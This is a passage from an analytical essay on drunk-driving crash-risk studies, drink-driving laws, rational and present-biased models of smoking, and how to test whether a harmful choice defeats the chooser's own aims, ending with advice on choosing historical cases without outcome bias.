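| **0.05 to 0.079** | 132 | 132 | 1.4 |
| **0.08 to 0.109** | 132 | 69 | 2.6 |
| **0.11 to 0.159** | 165 | 34 | 6.6 |
| **0.16 and over** | 158 | 10 | 21.4 |

The last column is an odds ratio, calculated the same way as for Doll and Hill's patients. The figure for 0.16 and over is uncertain because only ten comparison drivers had drunk that much. If the team had happened to stop twenty such drivers, the figure would have been about 11, which is still high enough to show a clear danger.

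The figures that became famous are higher than those in the table. The blog post *February 4 1964 drinking and driving* (2014) gives the risk as about twice a sober driver's at 0.06, six to seven times at 0.10, and more than 25 times at 0.15. These figures estimate the risk of *causing* a crash, whereas the table gives the risk of being in one. Many sober drivers are in crashes only because somebody else hit them.

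Borkenstein's team did not judge who was to blame in any particular crash. It assumed that every driver in a single-vehicle crash had caused it, as had exactly half of the 5,366 drivers in crashes with more than one vehicle. The other half, 2,683 drivers, were supposed to be innocent and to have drunk about as much as passing traffic. One can rework the table on this assumption. Of the comparison drivers, 0.58% had a BAC of 0.11 or more, so about 16 of the innocent drivers should have had one too. Subtracting them from the 323 drivers in crashes at that level leaves 307 who caused one. The same subtraction removes almost half of the sober drivers in crashes, leaving about 2,604 of 4,992. The relative risk of causing a crash is then

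(307 ÷ 44) ÷ (2,604 ÷ 6,756) = about 18,

compared with about 10 for merely being in one. Allsop called the procedure "somewhat arbitrary" and thought its results needed considerable caution.

*Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, a later German study by Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath, used police findings of responsibility instead of guessing who was at fault. The researchers had police in northern Bavaria breath-test drivers after crashes in 1993, then compared 1,968 drivers responsible for crashes with some 9,000 drivers from a roadside survey. At a BAC of 0.14 to 0.16, the risk of causing a crash was again about 25 times a sober driver's.

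Fisher's objection to the smoking studies also applies here, since nobody had assigned the Grand Rapids drivers to drink. Perhaps reckless people drink more and would crash even if sober. The team checked age, sex, mileage, education, race, marital status, occupation and drinking habits one at a time, and found that within every group, alcohol level still distinguished drivers who crashed from those who did not. By Cornfield's rule, an unmeasured trait could account for the whole difference only if it were at least 21 times as common among drivers with an alcohol level of 0.16 or more as among sober drivers.

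Unlike Doll and Hill, researchers on drunk driving could also run experiments in which they gave volunteers measured drinks and observed the effects. *Blood Alcohol Concentration Limit for Driving* (2009), a policy review from the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine, describes a survey of 112 articles in which most experiments found significant impairment by a concentration of 0.05. In tests on 168 drivers, most were worse at some important task at only 0.02. Laboratory driving tasks are not crashes, but together with the Grand Rapids data, these results leave very little of the link between drinking and crashes that a reckless personality could explain.

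### Why a little alcohol looked safe

Oddly, the table's second row shows that drivers with a BAC between 0.01 and 0.049 crashed slightly less often than sober drivers. Borkenstein's report suggested that this "dip" arose either because a small drink improves driving or because the people who stop at a small drink are better drivers for some other reason.

Allsop first tested whether the dip was real. At blood alcohol levels from 0.01 to 0.039, where the dip was deepest, he found that the differences from sober drivers were well within what chance would produce. His test statistic was 2.44, and it needed to reach 7.82 to be significant. But according to Romano and Camp, several later studies also found the dip, so chance probably doesn't fully explain it.

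Alcohol could seem to prevent crashes even if it made every driver worse. Suppose some people rarely drink and others drink every day, and the daily drinkers are safer drivers to begin with, perhaps because most of them are middle-aged.

| *Invented figures* | Sober trips | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 | Trips after one drink | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare drinkers** | 9,000 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
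| **Daily drinkers** | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 9,000 | 45 | 5 |
| **Everyone** | 10,000 | 94 | 9.4 | 10,000 | 57 | 5.7 |

One drink raises the crash rate from 10 to 12 among rare drinkers and from 4 to 5 among daily drinkers. Yet in the bottom row, which combines the two groups, one drink appears to cut crashes by about 40%. Rare drinkers, who crash more often, make nearly all the sober trips, and daily drinkers make nearly all the trips after a drink, so the bottom row mostly compares rare drinkers with daily drinkers.

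Something like this happened in Grand Rapids. People who drank once a year or less made up 44% of the sober comparison drivers, but only 16% of those between 0.01 and 0.049. Daily drinkers went from 8% to 25%. When sober, the daily drinkers crashed at well under half the rate of the people who hardly drank. Allsop separated the drivers by how often they drank and compared each group's risk at 0.01 to 0.049 with its risk when sober:

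| Drinks alcohol | Relative risk at 0.01 to 0.049 |
|---|---|
| **Yearly or less** | 1.19 |
| **Monthly** | 1.06 |
| **Weekly** | 1.09 |
| **Three times a week** | 1.13 |
| **Daily** | 1.46 |
| **All drivers together** | 0.94 |

Risk rises in all five groups but falls in the total. Only the increase for daily drinkers is statistically significant by itself, so Allsop's table explains the dip better than it proves that one drink is dangerous. *The Grand Rapids Dip Revisited* (Hurst, Harte and Frith, 1994) corrected the whole curve for the mix of drivers at each alcohol level. In the corrected curve, risk rises from the first drink, whatever the driver's drinking habits.

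Krüger and colleagues found a second cause of the dip. The Grand Rapids calculation assumed that innocent drivers in crashes had drunk the same amounts as passing traffic, but in the German data they had not. If the innocent drivers in Grand Rapids included fewer light drinkers than the traffic did, Borkenstein's team subtracted too many light drinkers and made them look safer than they were. This cannot explain the whole dip, because the Germans found one without relying on the assumption. At blood alcohol levels between 0.02 and 0.04, they counted 21 drivers responsible for crashes, when they would have expected 30 at the sober rate.

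The daily drinkers in Grand Rapids were safer drivers partly because they belonged to safer age groups and occupations, so their record doesn't show that daily drinking improves driving.

### What happens in fatal crashes

Most crashes in the Grand Rapids study caused only property damage, and too few were fatal for the researchers to study deaths separately. A bigger American study in Fort Lauderdale and Long Beach, which Blomberg and colleagues reported in 2005, had the same limitation but used better statistical methods. According to AAAM, it found that crash risk was 18% higher at 0.04 than with no alcohol, 38% higher at 0.05, 63% higher at 0.06 and 109% higher at 0.07. These increases are modest, and a driver at 0.05 might reasonably disregard them.

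The risk of death rises more steeply with BAC. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas, in *Alcohol-related relative risk of driver fatalities and driver involvement in fatal crashes* (2000), combined the national register of fatal crashes with a 1996 roadside survey of ordinary drivers. They estimated that at a BAC of 0.09, the risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash was 11.4 times the sober risk for drivers aged 35 and over, and 51.9 times for men aged 16 to 20. If a young man's risk grows by a constant factor with each extra 0.02, that factor is about 2.4 (2.4^4.5 ≈ 52).

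Allsop's later review of findings from several countries found that the risk of being in a fatal crash is about double the normal level at a blood alcohol level of 0.03, five times at 0.05 and ten times at 0.08. The Grand Rapids study had understated the harm, and the limits it inspired probably allowed more harm than legislators realised. A driver with 25 times the normal risk of causing a crash could still have been driving legally under the 0.15 standard that American states used in the 1950s.

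### Law, enforcement and opinion

Norway had already adopted a fixed blood alcohol limit of 0.05 in 1936. Exceeding it was an offence in itself, so prosecutors did not have to prove that a driver was drunk. *Young adults in motor vehicle collisions in Norway* notes that Norway cut the limit to about 0.02 in 2001. Scandinavian courts also became famous for jailing first offenders. But in the 1970s the American sociologist H. Laurence Ross found no proof that the Scandinavian laws had reduced drunk driving. Reed describes how Ross tracked crash figures in Sweden, Norway and Finland and saw no change after the laws changed. He could have missed a real effect, because the laws were old and had tightened gradually.

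The effect of a drunk-driving law is easier to see in Britain, where the law changed abruptly. The Road Safety Act of 1967 set a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% and let police demand a breath test from drivers who had crashed, committed a traffic offence or given reason to suspect drinking. The government had wanted random tests but dropped them after strong political opposition, according to Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety. In the three months after the law took effect, road deaths were 23% lower than a year earlier. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when people drink most, fell by 66%.

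The Act's effect did not last. Before the Act, 27% of drivers who died on the road were over the new limit. The figure fell to 17% the following year, but by 1975 it had reached 36% in England and Wales. Ross argued that publicity had convinced drivers they would be caught, and that they then learned from experience that they would not. A 1975 police campaign in Cheshire gave some support to this explanation. Police announced that they would breath-test every driver who crashed or was stopped for a violation during drinking hours. Crashes fell, but the benefit disappeared a month after the publicised end of the campaign.

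In other countries, too, new alcohol limits lost most or all of their early effect. After Canada introduced its own limit of 0.08 in 1969, deaths ran about 8% below the expected level for two years and then returned to normal. When the Netherlands set a limit of 0.05 in 1974, the share of drivers over it fell from more than 15% to 2% in the first year, then rose back to 12% and stayed there for a decade.

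These episodes distinguish the effects of law from those of enforcement fairly well. The British statute was the same in 1975 as in 1968, but drivers had changed their estimate of the risk of arrest. But more policing did not always work. In King County, Washington, special patrols raised arrests without any detectable change in deaths or injuries. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol fell from 63% to 38% during similar patrols, but there was no comparison county to show whether the patrols were responsible.

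The effect of public opinion is hard to isolate. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her thirteen-year-old daughter. The organisation supported victims, published report cards on the states and lobbied their legislatures. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* reports that states passed more than 2,000 laws against alcohol-impaired driving in the years after 1982. It says the laws' separate effects are difficult to measure because a state would pass several at once, publicity crossed state borders, and most states did not test every driver in a fatal crash.

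*Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* describes an analysis of American data from 1982 to 2005 that attributed 44% of the fall in fatal crashes to five basic alcohol laws. The analysis attributed other parts of the fall to an ageing population and more women driving, and a small part to people drinking less. Changing attitudes do not appear as a separate item, but the 44% could include their effect, because the campaigners who got the laws passed were also telling millions of people that drunk driving was shameful.

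Some evidence suggests that attitudes helped. The British drivers Ross studied went back to their old habits within a few years when only fear of arrest held them back. By 2020, according to Allsop, very large majorities in European countries regarded drink-driving as socially unacceptable. He and others compared trends in more than twenty European countries. In about two-thirds of them, alcohol-related road deaths were falling faster than other road deaths, and the average difference was about a percentage point a year. Better cars and hospitals cannot easily explain that gap, since they help sober crash victims too. Continued enforcement could explain it as well as shame could, and no study described here separates their effects.

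### Gusfield and the "killer drunk"

In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued that the campaign against drunk driving was partly a morality play, in which officials and campaigners constructed the "killer drunk" as the villain. In his view, this focus on the individual driver drew attention away from other causes of road deaths, such as unsafe cars, badly designed roads and the lack of any other way home from a bar.

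He had good reason to question the statistics. American officials used to say that alcohol was involved in about half of traffic deaths. But "alcohol-related" meant only that a driver, or sometimes anyone else in the accident, had alcohol in the blood. The term covered an accident in which a driver who had drunk one beer was hit from behind at a red light. In Grand Rapids, 17% of the drivers in crashes had a BAC of at least 0.01, but so did 11% of the comparison drivers, who had not crashed.

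A fairer measure is the number of crashes that would not have happened if nobody had been drinking. Krüger and colleagues calculated this for Bavaria. Drivers with some alcohol in their blood were responsible for 330 of the 1,968 crashes in the sample. At the sober rate, they would have caused 117, so alcohol accounts for the other 213, or about 11% of all crashes. Reed made a similar calculation for American traffic deaths in 1977 and estimated that perfect sobriety would have prevented at most 11,700 of the 49,500. This is about 24%, roughly half of what the slogan implied.

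The word "killer" also fits Reed's figures poorly, because he estimated that between 61% and 78% of the people who die in drink-driving crashes are the drinking drivers themselves. The rest, a very large number, are passengers, pedestrians and other motorists, and their deaths are why drunk driving counts as a harm to others as well as to the driver.

None of this changes the relationship between alcohol and crash risk. If moral disapproval had created the danger, we would expect it to fade when a machine measured the alcohol and nobody assigned blame. The Grand Rapids table meets both conditions, and its relative risk still rises from about 1 to 21. The rise is steeper in crashes that involved only one driver, where police had no sober motorist to side with. In those crashes, drivers at 0.11 and over had about 65 times the sober risk, compared with 7 times in crashes between two drivers.

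Gusfield was therefore right about drunk driving's share of road deaths, but wrong if he is read as doubting the danger. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.16 is far more likely to crash than a sober one, which is enough to condemn the choice to drive drunk. But most people who die on the roads would still have died if everybody had been sober. That is a good reason to spend money on seat belts and crash barriers too, which protect people from both drunk and sober drivers. Some deaths could be prevented either by fixing roads or by stopping drunk drivers, so a government does not have to blame a single cause.

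### The argument over 0.05

Drunk driving still kills many people. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or above, up from just under 10,000 in 2011. These were about 30% of all traffic deaths in 2023. Britain's Department for Transport estimates that about 260 people died in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the limit, around 16% of road deaths.

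Hardly anyone now defends driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.15 percent, but people still disagree about drivers who have had two or three drinks. Most of the European Union had adopted a limit of 0.05 by 2012, and Scotland followed in 2014. England and Wales kept their 1967 limit of 0.08, but in January 2026 the British government proposed lowering it and opened a consultation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has recommended 0.05 since 2013. Utah adopted it at the end of 2018 and was still the only state with that limit at the start of 2026, although legislators in several others had tried to adopt it.

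Supporters of a lower limit point to the fatal-crash curve and to results from other places that lowered theirs. Queensland lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 in 1982, eight years before it introduced random breath tests, and fatal collisions fell by 18%. In New South Wales, the estimated fall was 8%. AAAM, which reviewed these studies, recommends 0.05 for every country, so its selection may be somewhat biased. But it does report that after Denmark lowered its limit in 1998, crashes involving alcohol did not decline in the first year, even though more drivers said they would have at most one drink. Researchers who compared Scotland with England and Wales after Scotland lowered its limit in 2014 also found no fall in crashes.

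Krüger and colleagues made the best numerical argument against lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.05. They calculated that drivers below 0.08 accounted for only 4% of the crashes that alcohol caused in Bavaria, so the lower limit could not prevent more than that. The 4% is probably too low. It represents 9 excess crashes out of 213, and they reached the 9 by subtracting 11 crashes that very small amounts of alcohol had supposedly prevented. If alcohol did not prevent those crashes, drivers between 0.04 and 0.08 account for 20 of the 213, or about 9%. Their figures also cover crashes of every severity, so they are of little use for estimating deaths. For England and Wales, Allsop estimated that for every four deaths in crashes where someone was over 0.08, there was one more in a crash involving a drinking driver within the limit.

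Both calculations leave out the effect supporters care about most, which is that a lower limit may deter people who would have driven at 0.15, even though the old limit already covered them. After South Australia lowered its limit to 0.05 in 1991, the proportion of impaired drivers at 0.15 or above declined, but the number of drivers over the limit who died did not change significantly. Britain's experience after 1967 suggests that any deterrent effect will fade unless drivers keep encountering the police. How to label driving after two or three drinks is thus still unsettled, mostly because people disagree about what a new law would achieve. There is considerably better evidence that those drinks raise a driver's own risk of a fatal crash.

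## Testing a harmful choice against the chooser's own aims

Mountaineers know that people die on mountains, and few are confused about what they want. A smoker may likewise know that cigarettes kill, enjoy them anyway, and decide that the pleasure is worth the risk. His choice would then do serious harm without being a mistake by his own standards. Showing that it is a mistake requires evidence that he misjudged the danger or is failing to do what he wants.

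### The case for the rational smoker

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the University of Chicago economists Becker and Murphy (1988) made the best-known argument that addicts know what they are doing. They claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts foresee the consequences and follow a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over a lifetime.

In their model, a smoker carries a stock of past smoking that grows with every cigarette and fades when he stops. A bigger stock makes him worse off, because his health suffers and the same cigarette satisfies him less. It also makes him want the next cigarette more. A smoker who foresees all this adds the value of the later harm to the shop price of each cigarette, and smokes it only if the pleasure is worth more than the total.

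As the stock grows, both the craving and the expected harm grow. He can become addicted if the craving grows faster. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when

(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *a* > *b*

where *a* is how much past smoking adds to the value of another cigarette, *b* is how quickly the harm from further smoking mounts as the stock grows, *σ* is how heavily the smoker discounts the future, and *δ* is how fast the effects of past smoking wear off. Impatient people therefore get addicted more easily, but a patient person can get addicted too if *a* is large enough. Nobody in the model has to make an error.

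The model explains several facts about smoking. It can have a tipping point, below which a person's smoking dwindles to nothing and above which it increases, so relatively few people smoke just a little. A stressful period can push someone past the tipping point and leave him addicted after the stress ends. A person with a strong addiction who decides to quit will quit abruptly. Critics objected that the theory portrayed addicts as happy. Becker and Murphy answered that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that taking the drug away would make them even unhappier.

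They also had evidence that smokers look ahead. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, presumably compared with what people would otherwise have smoked, since total American sales kept rising until 1982. Among men aged 21 to 24, smoking rates fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although most of the harm they were avoiding was decades away.

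The argument also requires smokers to know the risk, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that they overestimated it. As Slovic (1998) describes in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, interviewers telephoned more than 3,000 Americans aged 16 and over and asked how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The answers were much too high, and people aged 16 to 21 overestimated more than older people did. For comparison, the death rate for heavy smokers that Burney cited in 1959 comes to roughly 7 in 100 over forty years. People's estimates also helped predict whether they smoked and how much. If smokers already overestimate the danger, telling them the true risk would tend to increase smoking.

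### What smokers did not foresee

The psychologist Slovic thought a number out of 100 captured very little of what a smoker needs to know. It leaves out how bad the disease is. When another researcher asked people to judge 43 risks, they rated catching a cold and being bothered by a drunk on the subway far above smoking and AIDS, apparently because colds and drunks are more common. A teenager could indeed give the right number for lung cancer without knowing what having it is like, but the same is true of most serious risks. If a rational choice required knowing what the worst outcome feels like, hardly anyone could rationally ride a motorcycle.

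The survey also asked about 100 other smokers. People tend to think their own risk is lower than that of others in the same situation, especially when they believe they can control the danger. Viscusi did not accept that this bias affects smokers, and two years later, in *Rejoinder* (2000), Slovic was still criticising him for neglecting it.

Smokers take their risk one cigarette at a time, and a pack a day for forty years comes to about 300,000 cigarettes. Slovic asked 321 high school students in a small Oregon town about a person who starts smoking a pack a day at 16. Almost all of them, smokers included, agreed that the habit would eventually harm the person's health. But about a third of those who smoked six or more cigarettes a day saw no risk in the first few years, and half thought harm was rare until someone had smoked steadily for many years.

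These beliefs are less foolish than they sound, because the risk of lung cancer rises so steeply with years of smoking that someone who stopped after three years would avoid most of it. But many young smokers will not stop, and Slovic's best objection is that they fail to foresee this.

Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then, according to Gruber and Köszegi in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). This gap doesn't by itself prove that the students misjudged their chances, because a student with a 55% chance of quitting can honestly say that he will probably quit. If everyone who predicted quitting had that chance, and nobody else quit, 0.56 × 0.55, or about 31% of the whole group, would quit.

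Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, expecting to quit did not predict quitting. Five years later, 74% of those who had expected to stop by then were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue. Slovic also reports that 48% of seniors who smoked one to five cigarettes a day were smoking more when researchers contacted them again five or six years later.

In Becker and Murphy's model, an addict foresees how smoking now will change what he wants later. But a student who starts because he wrongly expects to stop at 23 is mistaken about the most important drawback of smoking, even if he overestimates the risk of cancer.

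### Whether "everyone knew"

What smokers could have foreseen also depends on when they started. A man who took up cigarettes in 1940 had almost no good evidence about the risks. The Gallup poll and the Tobacco Institute's film test suggest that most Americans did not accept in 1954 that smoking caused lung cancer, but did by 1973. The US Surgeon General did not publish a full report declaring nicotine addictive until 1988. Many people therefore learned about the cancer risk after they were addicted but before that report came out.

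American courts have had to consider who knew what, because a smoker who understood the danger has a weaker claim against the company that sold him the cigarettes. Proctor, in *Everyone knew but no one had proof*, describes two arguments that historians have made on the industry's behalf. One is that everybody has always known cigarettes are harmful, so smokers have only themselves to blame. The other is that doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies acted responsibly in saying there was no proof. These arguments seem to conflict, but they could both be true if ordinary people suspected cigarettes on weak grounds while scientists waited for better evidence. Proctor has testified for plaintiffs, so he is not neutral.

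Viscusi testified for the manufacturers when the US government sued Philip Morris and other cigarette companies. In *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, he said that for at least twenty years, which would mean since about the mid-1980s, the public had believed smoking was more dangerous than scientists estimated, and nearly everyone had understood that it could be hard to quit. The trial judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public about the health risks and about addiction. Her ruling concerned the companies' conduct, so some smokers could still have known the truth. But even if Viscusi was right about the years he described, anyone who became addicted in 1955 knew a good deal less about the risks.

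### Planning to quit tomorrow

Knowing the facts does not make quitting easy. VanFrank and colleagues found that most American smokers want to quit but few have recently succeeded. Gruber and Köszegi cite estimates from as far back as the early 1990s that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit, that 38 million of the 46 million smokers had tried at some point, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week.

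A rational addict might also try to quit and fail, either because he is finding out how hard it is or because he is betting that this week will be easy. But the average smoker was trying once every eight and a half months, and it is hard to believe that people need so many attempts to learn that quitting is difficult.

Many smokers also say they wish they had never started. In 1998 Slovic asked 58 University of Oregon students who smoked daily whether they would start smoking if they could go back. Of these, 55% said no and 36% said yes. Among those who had smoked for at least five years, 65% said no. The sample was small, but a much larger telephone survey found even more regret. *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries* (Fong et al., 2004) reported that about 90% of adult smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia agreed that they would not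 start if they could go back.

The finding that 90% of smokers regret starting is weaker evidence than it seems. People may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and agreeing with a statement over the telephone commits them to nothing. Some of those smokers started before they could have known the risks, so their regret may show that they were misinformed then rather than that they lack resolve now. A person can also regret a reasonable gamble that turned out badly. Still, if most smokers had weighed everything up correctly at the start, it would be surprising for 90% to wish they had chosen differently.

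Gruber and Köszegi's explanation is *present bias*, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. They keep Becker and Murphy's account of addiction but change how the smoker values the future. He counts today's pleasures and pains in full and multiplies everything later by an additional factor, *β*, which is less than 1. The experiments they review suggest *β* is about 0.6 or 0.7, or somewhat higher.

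Clare is an invented smoker with a *β* of 0.7. A day's cigarettes give her 10 units of pleasure on the day and 12 units of harm later on. To keep the sums short, the example ignores any other discounting and the way today's smoking feeds tomorrow's craving. This is how she scores two days of smoking from where she stands this morning:

| | Pleasure | Later harm | Clare's score this morning |
|---|---|---|---|
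| **Smoking today** | 10 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | +1.6 |
| **Smoking tomorrow** | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | −1.4 |

Clare smokes today and sincerely plans to quit tomorrow. The next day, the first row applies again, and she smokes. After a year she has planned to quit 365 times. Counting pleasure and harm at full value, she has lost 2 units a day, or 730 in all. *Smoking Cessation* models a similar pattern over a longer period, in which procrastination leads smokers to keep raising the age at which they plan to stop.

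If Clare believes each morning that tomorrow will be different, Gruber and Köszegi would call her *naive*. If she knows that she will give in again, she is *sophisticated*, and she may look for ways to limit her own future choices. Real smokers do this by betting with friends that they will quit, or by telling everyone their plan so that smoking will embarrass them. In one study, subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked over a daily limit. A rational addict might buy something that makes quitting less unpleasant, but he has no reason to make smoking more unpleasant, because he can stop when stopping is worth it.

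Cigarette sales do not show whether the buyers are rational addicts or present-biased. Gruber and Köszegi looked at months when an American state had passed a cigarette tax increase that had not yet taken effect. In birth records covering about four million mothers a year, they found that women smoked less once the increase was law, before they had to pay it. These smokers were clearly thinking ahead, but present-biased smokers do that too, and the data were too imprecise to separate them from rational addicts. One model may not fit everybody, since Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers acted with much less regard for the future than others. VoxEU's *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man* states that convincing proof of Becker's theory "has continued to elude economists".

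The best cigarette tax depends on which model of smokers' choices is right. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that each pack does about $30 of damage to the smoker, roughly 100 times the estimated cost to other people. If smokers are rational addicts, they have already taken the $30 into account, and the government should ignore it when setting the tax. If they have even modest present bias, the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher.

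### Whether cigarette taxes make smokers happier

Researchers might learn something about smokers' aims from a tax if they measured happiness instead of sales. Suppose the government adds a tax worth 2 units to a day's cigarettes. Clare's score for smoking today becomes 10 − 2 − 8.4 = −0.4, so she stops. She gives up the 1.6 she would have scored today, but every later day without cigarettes is worth 1.4 to her, so two such days more than make up for the loss. She should welcome the tax if she is sophisticated, but if she is naive, she thinks she was going to quit tomorrow anyway and sees the tax as a nuisance.

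Dan, who has no present bias, gets 10 units of pleasure and 9 units of harm from a day's cigarettes, a net gain of 1. The same tax turns that gain into a loss of 1, so he stops too, but he is worse off than before.

In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) tried to find out which smoker is more typical. They matched the cigarette tax in each state or province to national surveys that had asked Americans since the 1970s and Canadians since the 1980s how happy they were. Because a tax changes who smokes, they used age, education, income and other details to predict how likely each person was to smoke, rather than comparing smokers with non-smokers. They then checked whether likely smokers became happier relative to other people when the tax rose.

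Each extra cent of cigarette tax reduced the share of predicted smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and by 0.048 in Canada. Beer, petrol and general sales taxes had no comparable effect, which makes it less likely that people were responding to how the government spent the money.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that a 50-cent tax would raise an American smoker's happiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, and that cutting smoking by 60% would eliminate unhappiness among smokers. Gruber and Mullainathan admit that the effects are very large. Likely smokers also differ from other people in education and income, so anything else that improved life for less educated people in states that were raising taxes would look like an effect of the tax. The usual statistical checks did not remove the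 result but could not rule out every such cause.

The finding is also hard to reconcile with the high school seniors' apparent naivety about quitting because, as Gruber and Mullainathan acknowledge, naive smokers should feel worse off when a tax rises. They might feel better later, after cutting down, but that is a guess. The study is some evidence that many smokers are more like Clare than Dan, but it is poor evidence of how much a tax helps them.

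### Drunk drivers

The own-standards test is easy to apply in some drunk driving cases because alcohol impairs the judgment a driver uses to decide whether to drive. Suppose a man drives to a party, arranges to leave his car there overnight, and then drives it home after six drinks. His plan and his action conflict, as Clare's do, but there is much less doubt about which one matches his own standards. The test requires a chance to reflect, and he had that chance only when he was sober.

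Another man decides at breakfast to drive to the bar, drink, and drive home. He is sober when he chooses, so he fails the test only if he has the facts wrong or overlooks something he cares about. Suppose a sober drive home has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing him in a single-vehicle crash. Zador and colleagues estimate that a blood alcohol concentration of 0.09 multiplies this risk by 11.4 for drivers aged 35 and over, which makes it about 1 in 880,000. If he does this every week for twenty years, the total risk is around 1 in 840. A well-informed man might accept those odds to save the taxi fares.

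A drunk driver cannot accept the risks on behalf of a pedestrian. By Reed's estimate, most people who die in drink-driving crashes are the drinking drivers, and their deaths raise the same question as smokers' deaths. The other deaths raise a different question. Most drivers badly want to avoid killing anyone, so drunk driving may defeat one of their own aims, particularly if they underestimate the danger. But if a driver knew the risk and did not care, his choice would still pass the test of his own aims.

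Regret is a poor test of whether driving drunk went against the driver's own aims. Most drunk drivers get home safely and have nothing to regret, while a driver who has killed somebody will probably regret it whatever he thought beforehand. Researchers would do better to ask people, before they have had a drink, what they want to happen at the end of the night.

### If there is no inner rational chooser

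In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make the main objection to giving Clare's plans priority over her smoking. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a consistent, rational chooser inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what that chooser would pick without the shell's interference. Psychology, they say, gives no reason to think that this inner chooser exists.

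A smoker with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control could carry out any decision he reached. But he might still crave a cigarette at breakfast and dread cancer at night, and he could not work out by logic alone how much weight to give each feeling. One can call Clare's *β* of 0.7 an error, as Gruber and Köszegi do when they calculate their tax, or a taste for living in the present.

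Computer scientists have run into the same difficulty. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her some. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find flaws in all of them. Some would lead an assistant to influence people in ways they might not want, and others are so cautious that the assistant would do nothing in many situations.

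Much of the case against smoking still holds despite the objection, because it does not depend on an inner chooser. A student who expects to stop within five years and doesn't has made a false prediction, regardless of his deepest preferences, if he has any. The objection also does not apply to the harm that smokers and drunk drivers do to other people.

The test partly works even in Clare's case. On any morning when she has ten more days ahead of her, she scores smoking every day, including today, at 1.6 − (10 × 1.4) = −12.4, and giving up immediately at 0. The Clare who smokes this morning and the Clare who plans to stop tomorrow therefore agree that the whole habit is worse than quitting now. They disagree only about which of them should go without, so an observer can call the habit a mistake without deciding which is the real Clare.

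Infante and his colleagues could fairly reply that Clare is invented, and that real people's wishes are not so orderly. This is a good reason to give extra weight to smokers who bet against themselves or tear up their own money, because they, rather than an economist, have ranked their wishes, at least for the moment.

### A checklist

Some common kinds of evidence do not settle whether a choice passes or fails the own-standards test.

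| Evidence | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| **The choice kills or injures the people who make it** | Undecided, because they may have accepted the risk |
| **The choice harms other people** | Undecided, although it may be wrong for that reason alone |
| **Outsiders find the choice foolish or disgusting** | Undecided |
| **People cut back when the price rises or bad news comes out** | Undecided, because both Clare and Dan would do so |
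| **People say they want to stop** | Weak sign of failure, since saying so costs nothing |
| **People say they would not start again** | Moderate sign of failure, and a stronger one if they knew the risks when they started |
| **People try again and again to stop, and cannot** | Fairly strong sign of failure |
| **People are happier after something outside their control makes the choice harder** | Strong sign of failure if the comparison is fair, which is difficult to arrange |
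| **People wrongly predict their own later behaviour, and would have chosen differently if they had known** | Fails |
| **People change their minds when they learn the facts, and do not change back** | Fails |
| **People pay, or agree to penalties, to stop themselves** | Fails, unless they later reject the restriction after calm reflection |
| **People who know the facts have thought it over, still want to go on, and make no attempt to stop** | Passes for those people, even if most others fail |

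## Building a list of cases not chosen for their outcome

Smoking and drunk driving come to mind easily because society was badly wrong about them, so they are poor evidence of how well society usually judges. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust the label "mistake" in general needs other cases, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

### Why remembered cases mislead

People asked which common choices society has misjudged will probably mention cigarettes or the Victorian panic over masturbation. They are unlikely to mention drinking from a river below a sewage outlet, because everyone rightly calls that a mistake and there is no story to tell. They will also overlook warnings that failed without attracting attention. For example, a health department might advise against a food, then leave the advice out of its next leaflet when it turns out to be useless.

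Suppose a society has judged 100 once-accepted choices to be mistakes, and was right about 80 and wrong about 20. A man who remembers a tenth of the correct judgments and half of the wrong ones will list 8 correct and 10 wrong. He will conclude that society is wrong 56% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. A safety campaigner who remembers 16 correct judgments and 1 wrong one might conclude that the figure is 6%. Both have classified every case on their lists correctly, but recalling more cases won't fix their estimates, because a longer list from the same memory will be skewed in the same way.

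### Rules for a fairer list

A historian can avoid much of this bias by settling a few things before looking up how any case turned out:

- Choose the source and the period first. The source could be every warning in one childcare manual between 1940 and 1960, or every tenth habit that a medical journal condemned in 1900. Then keep all the cases, including the dull ones.
- State what counts as a label. One workable rule is that a government, a leading professional body or most of the popular manuals of the day must have called the choice harmful, irrational or wrong. Isaac Adler's suspicion of tobacco in 1912 would not qualify, because he was one doctor.
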